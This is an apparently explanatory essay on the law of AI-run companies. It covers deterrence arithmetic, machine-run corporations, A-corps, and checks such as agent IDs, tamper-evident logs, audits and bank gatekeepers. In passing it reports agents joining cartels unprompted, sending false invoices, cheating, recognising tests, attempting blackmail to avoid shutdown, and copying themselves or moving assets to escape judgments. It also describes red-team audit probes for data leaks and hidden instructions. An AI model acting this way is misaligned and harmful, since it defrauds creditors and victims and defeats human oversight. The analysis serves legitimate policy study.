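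Servers can count as a fixed place of business even if nobody works there, but usually only if the company has the machines at its disposal. Renting capacity in someone else's data centre is normally not enough. The Delaware company's Irish servers would therefore probably give Ireland little profit to tax. Ireland and the UK can also treat a foreign company as resident if people manage and control it from there. Applying that test to a software manager again raises the problem of deciding where the software is located.

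Sales taxes depend less on physical presence than profit taxes do. Since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, US states have been able to require sellers with no premises or staff in the state to collect sales tax from local customers. A buyer's address is much easier to find than an agent's location, so taxing sales may be the simplest way to tax companies run by agents. If governments keep the older rules for profits, a company without people or premises may owe profit tax mainly where it is registered or where its owner lives, which would make its registration more valuable to governments.

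### Competition for registrations

Federico Sturzenegger, Argentina's deregulation minister, wants his country to attract AI companies before other countries do. El Cronista reports that he predicted AI agents would account for 90 percent of GDP within ten years. With the right law, he said, Argentina could have 50 million people and 500 million AI agents that work for the whole world but pay taxes in Argentina.

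Delaware earns its money from registrations, largely by businesses that operate elsewhere, whereas Argentina hopes to tax what the agents produce. If each of Sturzenegger's 500 million agents made $1,000 a year in profit, taxed at 25 percent, Argentina would collect $125 billion a year. But an owner whose company earns $1 million would save $250,000 by moving it to a country with no profit tax. Hardly anyone would move to avoid Delaware's $1,000 annual tax on an AIC. Argentina's plan therefore depends on companies staying after other countries copy its law. Alejandro Rodríguez, a former member of Argentina's Congress, asked whether Argentina would be the only country competing for these companies. He also suggested that the companies could multiply Argentina's GDP by six without creating any jobs.

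The Argentine bill would replace a 1972 company law and allow both automated companies and companies governed by blockchain software (Muñoz 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). Critics raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. A Senate committee resumed work on the bill on 11 August (Ybarra 2026, *Senado*). Later that month the government decided to change it, mainly the part on automated companies (El Día 2026, *Reformar las reformas*). The bill reportedly gives the promoter unlimited liability. If the government drops that rule to attract founders, it will be an early sign that competition is weakening protection for creditors.

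American lawyers have argued for half a century about whether such competition improves company law. William Cary, a former chairman of the SEC, argued in 1974 that states were racing to the bottom. Managers choose where a company incorporates, so a state that wants incorporation fees has a reason to favour managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in companies with bad rules, which gives managers a reason to choose good rules. The evidence is mixed. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that the advantage had disappeared for large companies and faded over time.

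Winter's argument is weaker for AI-managed companies. They have no shares on a stock market, so no share price can fall when the rules are bad. Suppliers can still protect themselves by charging more or asking for payment in advance. But Open Casebook points out that competition between states does not address the interests of accident victims and the general public, who never agreed to deal with the company. The harm to them depends partly on how much the internal affairs rule covers. If it covers only disputes between owners and managers, a state's lax law mostly hurts people who chose it. If it also decides how much an owner must pay an injured driver in São Paulo, Delaware can sell owners protection from liability and leave injured Brazilians to bear the loss.

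Countries can limit this without agreeing on a single company law. Brazil could let Delaware law govern an AIC's inner affairs but require foreign sellers of dangerous equipment to carry insurance that pays Brazilian victims. The AIC would then have to meet Brazil's standard wherever it was registered. This rule is easier to enforce for pumps, which customs officers can stop at the border, than for advice that an agent sends by email.

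### Minutes against months

Speed makes collecting money much harder. If the Delaware company's agent learns at nine in the morning that the driver has sued, it could send $100,000 in stablecoins to a related company abroad within minutes and restart itself on servers in another country before noon. Delaware's company registry processes some filings within an hour for an extra fee, so a new ordinary company could be ready the same day.

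Legal help between countries is far slower than an agent. A US presidential review group found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to fulfil foreign requests for evidence. In that time, an agent that needs five minutes for each transfer could in principle move money more than 80,000 times. Courts can reverse transfers that a company makes to cheat its creditors, but the creditors first have to find out who received the money. If it passed through three countries and each request took ten months, tracing it one country at a time would take two and a half years.

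Some courts can act much faster. In an emergency, a judge in England or Ireland can freeze a defendant's assets within a day, without warning. But US federal courts generally can't freeze assets before judgment in an ordinary claim for money, so the driver's chances depend partly on where the money is when the case begins.

Many things also can't move at machine speed. A company can often assign its right to collect payments without asking its customers, but it usually needs the other party's consent to transfer its obligations. Banks check new customers before opening accounts, and moving pumps out of a warehouse takes a truck. An AIC would be slow to replace because a committee has to approve each application. The danger is greatest with companies that hold little except digital money, data and software, including those in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario that copy themselves offshore.

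Blycha and colleagues want to apply law before an agent acts, because courts answer legal questions slowly and only after the event. Each registered agent would carry a digital legal document, and software would check every action against the legislation, regulations and court decisions that apply at that moment. It could, for example, block a transfer that a freezing order prohibits. Someone would first have to tell the software which country's rules to use. That would be easy for a spending limit in a contract but much harder for the driver's claim, where Brazilian and Delaware law may disagree about whether the owner has to pay. The software would also need to receive a court's order before the agent moved the money, and it could do nothing about an agent outside the system.

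## Whether a company without people can be deterred

A company that can move its money before a court freezes it also has less reason to obey the law. Since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), economists have mostly modelled an offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty. People often don't reason this way, but an AI agent instructed to maximise profit might come closer to doing so.

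### When breaking the law pays

In the simplest version of the model, a breach pays when

G > p × min(F, A)

G is the gain, p is the chance of detection, F is the fine and A is what a court can take. The penalty is the smaller of F and A because a company can't lose more than it has.

Suppose a company that sells pump parts can make an extra $1 million by joining a price-fixing cartel. The chance of detection is 25 percent and the fine is $10 million, so the expected cost is $2.5 million and joining is unprofitable. But if the company has only $0.5 million that a court can take, the expected cost falls to $125,000, far less than the gain. Raising the fine to $100 million would change nothing. To deter this company, a court would have to be able to take at least $4 million, which is the gain divided by the chance of detection.

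The example assumes the company has already paid the $1 million to its owner. If the money is still in its account, a court can take $1.5 million and the expected cost is $375,000, which is still too little to deter the company.

A company with too few assets to pay what a court may order is judgment-proof. Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a company has too little reason to be careful and too much reason to enter risky businesses. People have long run risky businesses through companies with almost no assets, and the same problem limits the benefit of making an AI system liable for its own acts. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that the law treats as a person. The manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for its accidents, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owns nothing.

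Judgment-proof companies become even harder to deter once they face a claim they can't pay. After a $10 million claim, a company with $0.5 million has nothing left to lose from a second breach. Human managers sometimes gamble in this position too, but an agent could commit hundreds more breaches before the first hearing.

### What prison adds

Suppose the judgment-proof company has a human manager who would earn a $100,000 bonus from the cartel. She would pay $3 million to avoid prison, and has a one in five chance of going there if the authorities discover the cartel. Her expected cost is 0.25 × 0.2 × $3 million, or $150,000, which is more than her bonus, so she turns the cartel down even though the company would profit. If an AI agent replaces her, the only deterrent left is the company's expected cost of $125,000, which is far less than the $1 million gain.

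Employees can also make detection more likely. A cartel run by people depends on several of them keeping quiet, and the US Justice Department can decline to prosecute the first participant who confesses. An agent's logs may hold better evidence than any witness could give, but investigators will read them only if they already have a reason to.

The threat of prison is often weaker than in this example. The SEC brought its case over Knight Capital's trading error against the company alone. Even without a manager, prosecutors can still charge people, such as an owner who tells an agent to join a cartel, just as they could if the owner had told an employee to do it. The threat fails when an agent joins a cartel on its own initiative, as agents did in Vending-Bench, and no person knows.

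### Hoel and Aguirre's machine corporations

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre consider this gap so dangerous that they want to rule out companies without a responsible human. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue against legal personhood for AI in general. Their case against M-corps, the companies run by machines, goes roughly like this:

1. Companies have many of the rights that people have. They can own property, sue and, in the United States, spend money to influence elections.
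2. An AI agent that runs a company can use those rights.
3. An M-corp has nobody who can go to prison, so the worst it faces is a fine or dissolution.
4. Software can copy itself and people can't, so an M-corp can carry on through new companies when regulators act against it.
5. An M-corp can therefore break the law whenever the expected profit is greater than the expected fine.

Companies have these rights. *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026) goes further and claims that an AI running a company inherits them. This claim is too strong for a company like Delaware's AIC, whose owner could replace the agent at any time. It is closer to the truth for an LLC without members, where nobody has that power.

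Courts cannot imprison any company, including General Motors. An M-corp differs in having no managers to imprison, but it may still have an owner who knew what was going on. Copying an M-corp also takes more than copying its software.

The conclusion also depends on what the agent is like. GPT-6 Astra's honest record in Vending-Bench suggests that not every profitable agent will break a rule just because it can bear the penalty. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers design agents to obey the law. Where that works, it is better than deterrence because it doesn't depend on catching violations. But if law-abiding agents earn less, some owners will choose other agents.

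At least four US states already prohibit AI personhood. Markovic points out that these bans give little protection, because an M-corp would be an ordinary company run by software.

Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of M-corps that are registered in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country, already accepts organisations governed by blockchain software. When regulators go after one M-corp, the group files many court challenges at once, moves any assets the regulators could reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker runs many false identities on a computer network, except that here every identity is a real company with the right to sue.

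A hypothetical example shows why this could work. If 1,000 M-corps hold $100,000 each, a $10 million judgment against one of them recovers at most $100,000, or 0.1 percent of the group's wealth. If each lawsuit costs $200,000, a regulator would have to spend $200 million to take the group's $100 million. Courts can sometimes treat companies under common control as one, especially if they mix their money, but the regulator has to prove the connection first.

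The scenario's choice of the Marshall Islands is less convincing. A registry that accepts software-governed organisations may still want to know who is behind them, and the country depends heavily on American aid, so it would have good reason to listen if the US government objected. But the scenario needs only one willing registry, which could be in another country.

Hoel and Aguirre would require every company registered or doing business in a country to name at least one human who has real control over it and answers for its conduct. They also want a national register of AI agents. They admit that they haven't worked out how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another, or how to stop people from taking money to act as the responsible human. Both gaps are serious in their scenario, because the M-corps are all foreign companies and a group with $100 million can afford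 plenty of stand-ins.

### LoPucki's earlier warning

The law professor Lynn LoPucki gave a similar warning in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), which started from Bayern's method for putting a program in control of an LLC. LoPucki predicted that companies with no human controllers would at first do best in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activities, because their advantage over companies run by people is greatest there. A fraudulent parts dealer gains a lot from having no manager who can go to prison, while an honest dealer gains little because an honest manager is in little danger of it.

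*Algorithmic Entities* blames four features of company law:

- Programs can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, not only American LLCs.
- A company can move quickly from one country's law to another's.
- Governments, especially in the United States, often can't tell who controls the companies they register.
- Governments compete for registrations, so one that bans such companies may simply lose them to another.

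LoPucki also thought the decision would be hard to reverse. A passage quoted in Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) says that taking these powers away would require amending thousands of laws.

Hidden controllers remain a problem. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. There is also some evidence that agents can commit fraud without being told to. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, for example, Qwen 3.8 sent false invoices. People at the lab voided them, but a company without people would have had nobody to do so.

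LoPucki worried mostly about companies that hide that software runs them, whereas Hoel and Aguirre's M-corps can operate openly and fight in court. In the deterrence formula, concealment lowers p, the chance of detection, and moving assets among sister companies lowers A, the amount a court can take. A company that did both would be very hard to deter.

### Giving AI agents something to lose

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes almost the opposite remedy, that AI agents should run companies and control property so that they have something the law can take away.

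In one hypothetical case, a household lets an AI agent speed up its internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and brings in other agents built on several companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. It is hard to say how many AI actors were involved, let alone which of them to punish.

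Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that a court might need to establish. Thin identity is which human is behind an act, and thick identity is which AI is the same actor over time, with the same stable goals. They think the law needs thick identity as well because owners can't foresee or watch everything their agents do. A penalty deters an agent only if it sets back that agent's own goals, so fining an unrelated agent would deter nobody. This argument doesn't depend on AI agents being conscious.

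Their proposed A-corp can hold property, make contracts and go to court, much like Delaware's AIC. Its owners must be identifiable humans. Every act of the company must carry a secure digital certificate, and an act without one does not legally count as the company's. The owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass narrower permissions to other agents, such as to buy seals but not to sell the warehouse. A court can then trace any certified act to the company and its owner, which provides thin identity.

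Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. An AI needs resources to pursue any goal, above all computing power, and the A-corp holds them. A manager that gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals could lose everything, so it has a reason to test and audit the agents it works with. A-corps that choose badly run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single actors with coherent goals. Paying damages would reduce the resources available for those goals, so such an A-corp would take precautions even if none of its AIs cared about the law.

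The A-corp works by giving a company more to lose. Suppose an A-corp has only $0.5 million in cash, like the judgment-proof company, but expects future profits worth $4 million today. If a court would take the cash and dissolve the company, the A-corp stands to lose $4.5 million. At a 25 percent chance of detection, its expected loss is $1.125 million, so it should turn down a cartel that would earn it $1 million.

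Deterrence only works if the AI's goals last longer than its current task. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), host Daniel Filan suggests that property rights for AI may start to make sense once an AI's desires persist across many transactions. An agent whose only goal is the highest bank balance on 31 December has no reason to care about a fine the following March. A human manager who plans to leave in December has a similar incentive, but she still has savings and a career to protect afterwards.

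An agent with something to lose may also respond by hiding the breach. Suppose an A-corp with $4.8 million at stake can spend $50,000 on concealment to cut the chance of detection from 25 to 15 percent. Its expected cost, including the concealment, falls from $1.2 million to $770,000, so the $1 million cartel becomes profitable again. Arbel and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown.

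There is little direct evidence on how agents respond to penalties. In Vaid's experiments, a note that an audit had reversed a previously accepted cheat lowered the share of agents that cheated from 94 to 68 percent. That suggests a weak response to consequences, and those agents had no property to lose.

### An agent that copies itself before the judgment

Suppose the A-corp holds all of its $4.8 million as money and has joined the cartel. When its agent learns of the investigation, the agent copies itself into a new company. Whether the cartel was worth joining depends on what happens to the money.

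| What the agent does | What a court can take | Expected cost at 25% | Does the cartel pay? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Copies itself and leaves the money behind | $4.8 million | $1.2 million | No |
| Also moves $4.5 million to a known sister company, and a court recovers half of that | $2.55 million | $637,500 | Yes |
| Also moves $4.5 million where nobody can find it | $0.3 million | $75,000 | Yes |

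If the money stays behind, losing it still deters the copy, which has the same goals as the original and now has $4.8 million less to spend on them. To escape a fine, the company therefore has to move its assets as well as copy its software, contrary to what Hoel and Aguirre's argument might suggest.

If the money goes to a sister company that is also an A-corp, the certificates show who sent it and who owns the recipient, which makes it easier for a court to reverse the transfer. But the court would have to recover more than 82 percent of the $4.5 million to make the cartel unprofitable. Once the money reaches a company with no known owner, the A-corp rules give creditors almost no help.

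The threat of losing the company's property deters a copy of its agent only to the extent that the copy can't take that property with it. A warehouse, a licence and a good reputation under a registered name are hard to take, but data isn't. If $3 million of the company's value lies in customer data, pump designs and the agent's own notes, a court can seize the originals while the copy keeps using its duplicates.

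Copies also create a problem for thick identity. An A-corp's manager has a reason to share control only with agents that share its goals, and a copy of itself is the obvious candidate. A thousand A-corps run by copies might therefore act as one while keeping a thousand separate liability shields, much like the group in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario. Thin identity would at least show regulators that the companies belong together if they all had the same owner. But if the owners were strangers who had rented the same model, treating the companies as one would make each owner liable for the others' offences.

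### Comparing the remedies

Several remedies are meant to put more at stake. The table applies some of them to the judgment-proof company, which has $0.5 million and can gain $1 million from a cartel.

| Remedy | Most it can cost | Expected cost at 25% | Does the cartel pay? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | $0.5 million | $125,000 | Yes |
| Minimum capital of $4.5 million, held by a bank | $4.5 million | $1.125 million | No |
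| Owner liability, with an owner worth $20 million | $10 million | $2.5 million | No |
| Owner liability, with an owner worth $0.2 million | $0.7 million | $175,000 | Yes |
| Dissolution, with no future profits to lose | $0.5 million | $125,000 | Yes |
| Dissolution, with future profits worth $4 million | $4.5 million | $1.125 million | No |

A minimum capital requirement is the simplest remedy, but who holds the money matters as much as the amount. Delaware's capital test would leave it with the company, where the agent could spend or move it. A deposit with a bank or the state would remain there when the agent copied itself. The drawback is the cost to honest businesses, whose investors would lose $360,000 a year by tying up $4.5 million if they could earn 8 percent elsewhere. If the chance of detection were 5 percent instead of 25, the company would need $20 million at stake.

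Even a small deposit would make a Sybil attack much less attractive, because each additional company would need its own. At $50,000 each, the 1,000 companies in the earlier example would have to tie up $50 million. But a deposit that small couldn't deter an individual company from a profitable breach.

Compulsory insurance works better against accidents than against cartels. Suppose a company with $100,000 sells pressure parts and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 million accident. A $2,000 test would halve that chance and so prevent $2,500 of expected harm. But the company can't lose more than its $100,000, so it would save only $50 in expected losses and would skip the test. An insurer that had to cover the full $5 million could cut the premium by $2,500 for companies that run the test, which would make the test worth buying.

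However, Shavell showed in later work that compulsory insurance can make customers less careful if insurers can't observe how careful they are. AI agents may be easier to check than people, since an insurer can test a copy of the agent before selling the policy. But copies also make the insurer's risk harder to bear. An insurer that covers 1,000 such companies can expect about one accident a year, but if they all use the same agent, one shared fault could cause 1,000 accidents and $5 billion in claims. Insurers would probably respond with caps or exclusions, which would leave victims unprotected in the worst case. Policies also commonly exclude fines and deliberate wrongdoing, so they would do little to deter a cartel.

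Owner liability falls on the person who chooses the agent and sets its goal. The owner can't follow every decision but can decide what the agent may spend and whom it may contact. According to *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026), Argentina's bill requires a human promoter with unlimited liability. But humans can be judgment-proof too, so a founder with assets to lose might pay someone without savings to be the promoter. Unlimited liability also discourages investors with small stakes. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a milder version in 1991, in which shareholders pay accident victims' unpaid damages in proportion to their holdings, so a 1 percent owner owes 1 percent.

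Making a human responsible for the company restores the threat of prison, but only if that person actually oversees it. In the 1990s a few residents of Sark, a tiny island in the English Channel, were each paid to serve as a director of more than a thousand companies. A director of 1,000 companies who works 2,000 hours a year has two hours a year for each. Prosecutors would also struggle to convict such a person of fraud, because a stand-in who never looks at the company does not know what it is doing.

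American law has a partial answer to that. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse. Prosecutors didn't have to prove he took part, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to. He was fined $250, and the doctrine mainly covers food and drug safety. A broader version with prison sentences would make stand-ins more expensive. Someone who faced a 1 percent annual chance of a sentence they would pay $3 million to avoid might ask for $30,000 a year, which a company making $1 million from a cartel could afford. Hoel and Aguirre's requirement of "real control" would do more if regulators tested whether the person could actually stop the agent and limited how many companies one person could answer for.

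Dissolution, which looks like the most drastic remedy, would deter a well-established A-corp far more than an M-corp with no reputation, licences or long contracts. Such an M-corp could be replaced for little more than a registration fee. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that governments already have an off-switch for AI-run companies, because a state can dissolve the companies it creates. This is legally correct, but dissolving a company doesn't switch off the software that ran it, and Delaware can't dissolve a company formed in the Marshall Islands.

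Alexander and Simon also distinguish permanently deleting an AI system from suspending it while storing its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and its current state. They are writing about hypothetical future AIs that the law treats as natural persons, but the distinction could also matter for companies. If a judgment means permanent deletion, an agent that pursues long-term goals has a strong reason to copy itself first. A suspension that a court can lift gives it less reason to do so, but only if it expects the court to keep its word.

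## Which outside checks remain effective

Deposits, insurance and owner liability deter a company only if people outside it can find out who is behind an agent and prove what the agent did. The company's own spending limits and stop switches don't help with this, because a company that wants to break the law can turn them off.

It helps to judge an outside check by whether it acts before the harm, can keep pace with an AI agent, works in other countries, and would still work if the company lied. A court fine does badly on most of these criteria because it comes after the harm, often years later, and is hard to collect abroad, though it doesn't depend on the company's honesty. The table gives rough assessments of five other checks.

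| Check | Acts before harm? | Keeps pace? | Works across borders? | Works if the company lies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs and registers | Yes, if others refuse agents without one | Yes | Only where others recognise the ID | Only if someone else verified the identity |
| Logs | No | Software can write them fast, but people read slowly | Better if the other party keeps a copy | Only with copies outside the company |
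| Audits | Before launch, yes | Not between audits | Depends on access to foreign records | Partly |
| Gatekeepers | Yes | Yes, for automatic blocks | Yes, especially banks | Often |
| Law built into the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, but someone has to choose the law | No, if the company can change the agent |

Their weak points differ, so a company that evades one check may still run into another.

### Agent IDs and registers

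A supplier in Vietnam with a disputed order can look up the Ohio pump maker but not its purchasing agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose to fix this with something like a licence plate:

1. Someone checks the identity of the person or company behind the agent.
2. They link that identity to one running copy of the agent, which gets its own ID.
3. The ID can carry certificates, for example about which tools the agent can use or how much it may do without asking.
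4. The supplier checks the ID before dealing with the agent.
5. If the agent causes trouble, the supplier reports the ID and others can refuse it.

The public doesn't have to see who is behind the ID. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for a lawsuit or a criminal investigation, much as internet providers do now.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of an agent that works across many websites and starts to send spam. Each website can cancel the agent's access and block its internet address, but the agent can move on to a website that has no record of it. A shared ID would let the next website recognise it.

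An ID shows who is behind an agent but not what they allowed it to do. Blycha and colleagues describe a bank's payment agent that receives instructions from a corporate customer's agent. The limits on what each may pay or request are in documents that neither agent can read. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, recommends giving an agent no more authority than the person who authorises it, and recording the delegation. If a purchasing manager can sign orders of up to $50,000, her agent's limit can be no higher. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems poorly handle agents that serve several people or start other agents, as the Ohio agent did when it made three copies of itself.

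The obvious objection to relying on IDs for agents is that identities can be false. A fraudster can steal an ID, or pay 1,000 people to lend their names to 1,000 agents. An ID is only as reliable as the check behind it, so one based on a verified company costs much more to fake than one based on an email address, which proves very little.

Investigators may also be able to trace some agents that nobody has registered. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes using "canaries", distinctive pieces of content that an agent picks up while it works. The vendor that supplies the agent can then search for the canary and identify the customer. Simple text canaries worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to hide. For operators who are trying to hide, the paper uses canaries that are recognizable by their meaning. These survive rewording, and filtering them out makes the agent worse at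 its task. The method depends on the vendor's cooperation, so it doesn't work when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computers.

Registration could also be expensive for small firms. A company that starts three copies of an agent a night would have to register about 1,100 a year. It would be cheaper to verify the company once and let it issue IDs to its own agents. In the design by Blycha and colleagues, each copy is listed under the agent that made it, and cancelling the original agent's authority also cancels that of its copies. Each country would eventually run its own register. An unregistered copy could still operate, but participating companies would refuse to deal with it. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on how many companies take part.

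### Logs as evidence

Suppose a supplier claims that the pump maker's agent lied about a rival's price. To settle this, a court would need a record of:

- which copy of the agent sent the message, and which model it was running on
- whose authority it had, and what its instructions and limits were at that moment
- what information it had, including the rival's real price
- what it sent, to whom and when

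When an AI agent misstates a rival's price, companies often keep no record of the real price or of the agent's instructions. A court needs the price to tell a lie from an honest mistake, and the instructions to tell whether a person asked for the lie.

The pump maker also has a reason to edit its log before anyone else reads it. IMDA recommends storing logs so that nobody can delete the record of a failure. One common method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the entry's contents and the previous fingerprint. Changing an entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider every hour, it can't secretly rewrite anything more than an hour old.

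This protects a log from later changes, but the company could still write false entries or leave some out from the start. The best safeguard against that is a second log kept by the other party. In the system Blycha and colleagues propose, each side signs a record of the terms it applied, and software compares the two. The pump maker would struggle to deny a message that the supplier had also recorded. The supplier's copy also helps across borders, because a Vietnamese court can order a Vietnamese company to produce it without waiting months for help from the United States. But two logs are little use against a cartel, since both sides want to hide the same messages.

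Storing logs is cheap, but reading them takes a long time. If a pricing agent changes 2 million prices a day and each entry takes up 2 kilobytes, a year of entries fills about 1.5 terabytes, which costs roughly $30 a month to store at 2 cents per gigabyte. An investigator who spent ten seconds on each entry would need almost 700 eight-hour days to read one day's log.

To find wrongdoing that nobody has complained about, software can search the agent's logs for known signs, such as messages to a competitor, and another AI model can look for less obvious ones. A person should then check the entries the model flags and a random sample of those it doesn't flag, in case it has the same blind spots as the agent.

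### What an auditor samples

Auditors traditionally sample decisions and retrace how people made them. But an AI agent can give different answers to the same request even when it is working as intended. In Corporate Board Member's *When The Audit Trail Is Only An Algorithm* (2026), a former deputy chief auditor of IBM argues that auditors therefore have to ask whether an output falls within an acceptable range, rather than whether someone followed the right process.

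Someone has to define that range before the test. For a pricing agent, it might run from the cost of a part to 20 percent above its list price. The auditor then has to give the agent the same request many times. If the agent goes outside the range in 2 percent of runs, a single run will miss the problem 98 percent of the time, while 150 runs have a 95 percent chance of finding it. Even after 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 percent. For an agent that sets 2 million prices a day, that could mean 20,000 prices outside the range.

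Auditors need to check how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself, because an agent can reach an acceptable result by breaking rules. If the purchasing agent gets a good price from an approved supplier by inventing a rival's quote, the invoice will still look correct. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a benchmark that examines the record of every step an agent takes, in situations where finishing the task conflicts with the rules. An auditor could examine the same kind of record for a sample of real jobs, but can't expect the agent to follow the same process each time.

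IMDA describes an outside test of an agent that answers employees' questions at City Developments, a Singapore property company. Testers from the consultancy Knovel Engineering used seven accounts with different access rights across four areas of the business. They held long conversations that moved gradually towards information the account was not allowed to see, such as a hotel's revenue for a property employee. They then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received, to check for leaks. They also gave the agent partly correct guesses about its hidden instructions, to see whether it would correct them.

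Even a good audit goes out of date when the company changes the model, the instructions or the agent's permissions. The former IBM auditor considers quarterly audits too slow and wants continuous monitoring. How often to check depends on what can go wrong between checks. At the software company Dayos, an agent handles about 60 percent of internal IT requests on its own, mostly simple ones such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample biweekly. That seems reasonable because the company can undo all of these actions. An agent that can contact competitors needs more frequent checks.

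Audits also have an incentive problem, because the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, perhaps because sites with something to hide had the most to gain from a certificate. An insurer or regulator could choose the auditor instead, and should also require some surprise tests and samples of real work, because an agent may recognise an announced test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in Vending-Bench.

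Small firms could share part of the cost of an audit. A $200,000 audit of a widely used agent comes to $200 each for 1,000 customers. But a shared audit wouldn't have found the access token with excessive permissions at PocketOS, because the token was part of that company's own setup.

### Banks and other gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is a business, such as a bank, whose service a company needs and which can refuse to provide it. Rules against money laundering already make banks check who is behind a company, and these rules work in much the same way in most countries. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the standards, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. When a company opens a bank account, the process is roughly this:

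1. The bank identifies the company and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Many countries count anyone who owns more than 25 percent.
2. If ownership doesn't settle the matter, the bank looks for someone who controls the company in another way.
3. If it finds nobody, it records the company's senior manager.
4. It monitors the account and reports suspicious payments to the authorities.

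Regulators can fine a bank that skips these steps. A country that doesn't enforce the standards risks being put on the Task Force's public lists, which would make foreign banks wary of its companies. This gives the Marshall Islands, for example, a reason to care about who controls the companies it registers, even without a treaty on AI.

An AI-managed company without members would fail at the third step, because its senior manager isn't a person. A Delaware AIC would have an owner whom the bank could trace. A group of 1,000 M-corps would need 1,000 accounts, and the same stand-in on hundreds of applications would look suspicious, at least if they all went to one bank or register.

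Blycha and colleagues report that some banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts because the industry has no agreed way to verify an agent, confirm what the customer authorised or decide who pays when something goes wrong. A payments association in the Asia-Pacific region has also warned that liability is unsettled when an agent exceeds its mandate. Gatekeepers such as these banks can act before legislators do, partly because they are protecting themselves from losses.

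Other gatekeepers are weaker. Every Delaware company needs a registered agent, a business in the state that receives legal papers for it, and must give that business the name of a contact person, who doesn't have to control the company. Cloud hosts can switch off an AI agent without its cooperation, but its owner may be able to restart it elsewhere. *Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, suggests building chips that would run only certified agents, since few companies make advanced AI chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Such chips would take years to spread, and they may not reach every agent. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 Anthropic report that found AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

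Agents can also move from one gatekeeper to the next, as Qwen 3.8 did when email providers blocked it. They can get around banks by using digital money. Issuers can freeze the largest stablecoins, but nobody can freeze a currency that has no issuer.

Banks sometimes fail as a check for less technical reasons, such as profit. Danske Bank's small Estonian branch handled about €200 billion for foreign customers between 2007 and 2015, much of it suspicious, and made large profits. A United Nations study in 2011 estimated that authorities seize less than 1 percent of the money that criminals launder. That is a poor result for the most established check in the table, although the estimate doesn't count crimes that the checks prevented.

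The most serious objection is that gatekeepers would have private power over who may trade. If checking a small company's agents costs a bank $500 a year and the account earns it $300, the bank will probably close the account even if the company is honest. Banks have already dropped whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer businesses, for similar reasons. A gatekeeper that sells its own AI agents would also have a reason to refuse its rivals' agents.

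Regulators could let a bank block a payment immediately but require it to give reasons within a few days and offer an appeal. A common standard for agent IDs would also help small companies by making each check cheaper. Blycha and colleagues think AI developers shouldn't own or run the legal infrastructure for agents, because they would be judging their own conduct. For the same reason, someone other than the bank should hear appeals against its refusals.

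### Law built into the agent

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to refuse illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out legal ones. Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each law into code, but current models can read laws as people do. Before acting, the agent would look for laws that might apply and perhaps predict what a court would decide, without assuming that it could bribe the judge or hide evidence. In hard cases it could ask a lawyer.

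Governments could test whether agents obey the law before anyone deploys them, and allow only those that score well enough. Courts could also let people cancel contracts that a lawless agent talked them into. O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about testing before deployment for agents that do government work, where lawsuits are a weak deterrent, but are unsure how much to require of private companies.

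Recent experiments suggest that agents are far from meeting this standard. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested whether agents obey websites that forbid automated copying of their data. When the instructions didn't mention the law, the agents complied less than 5 percent of the time. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) also found that agents tend to put the task ahead of the law.

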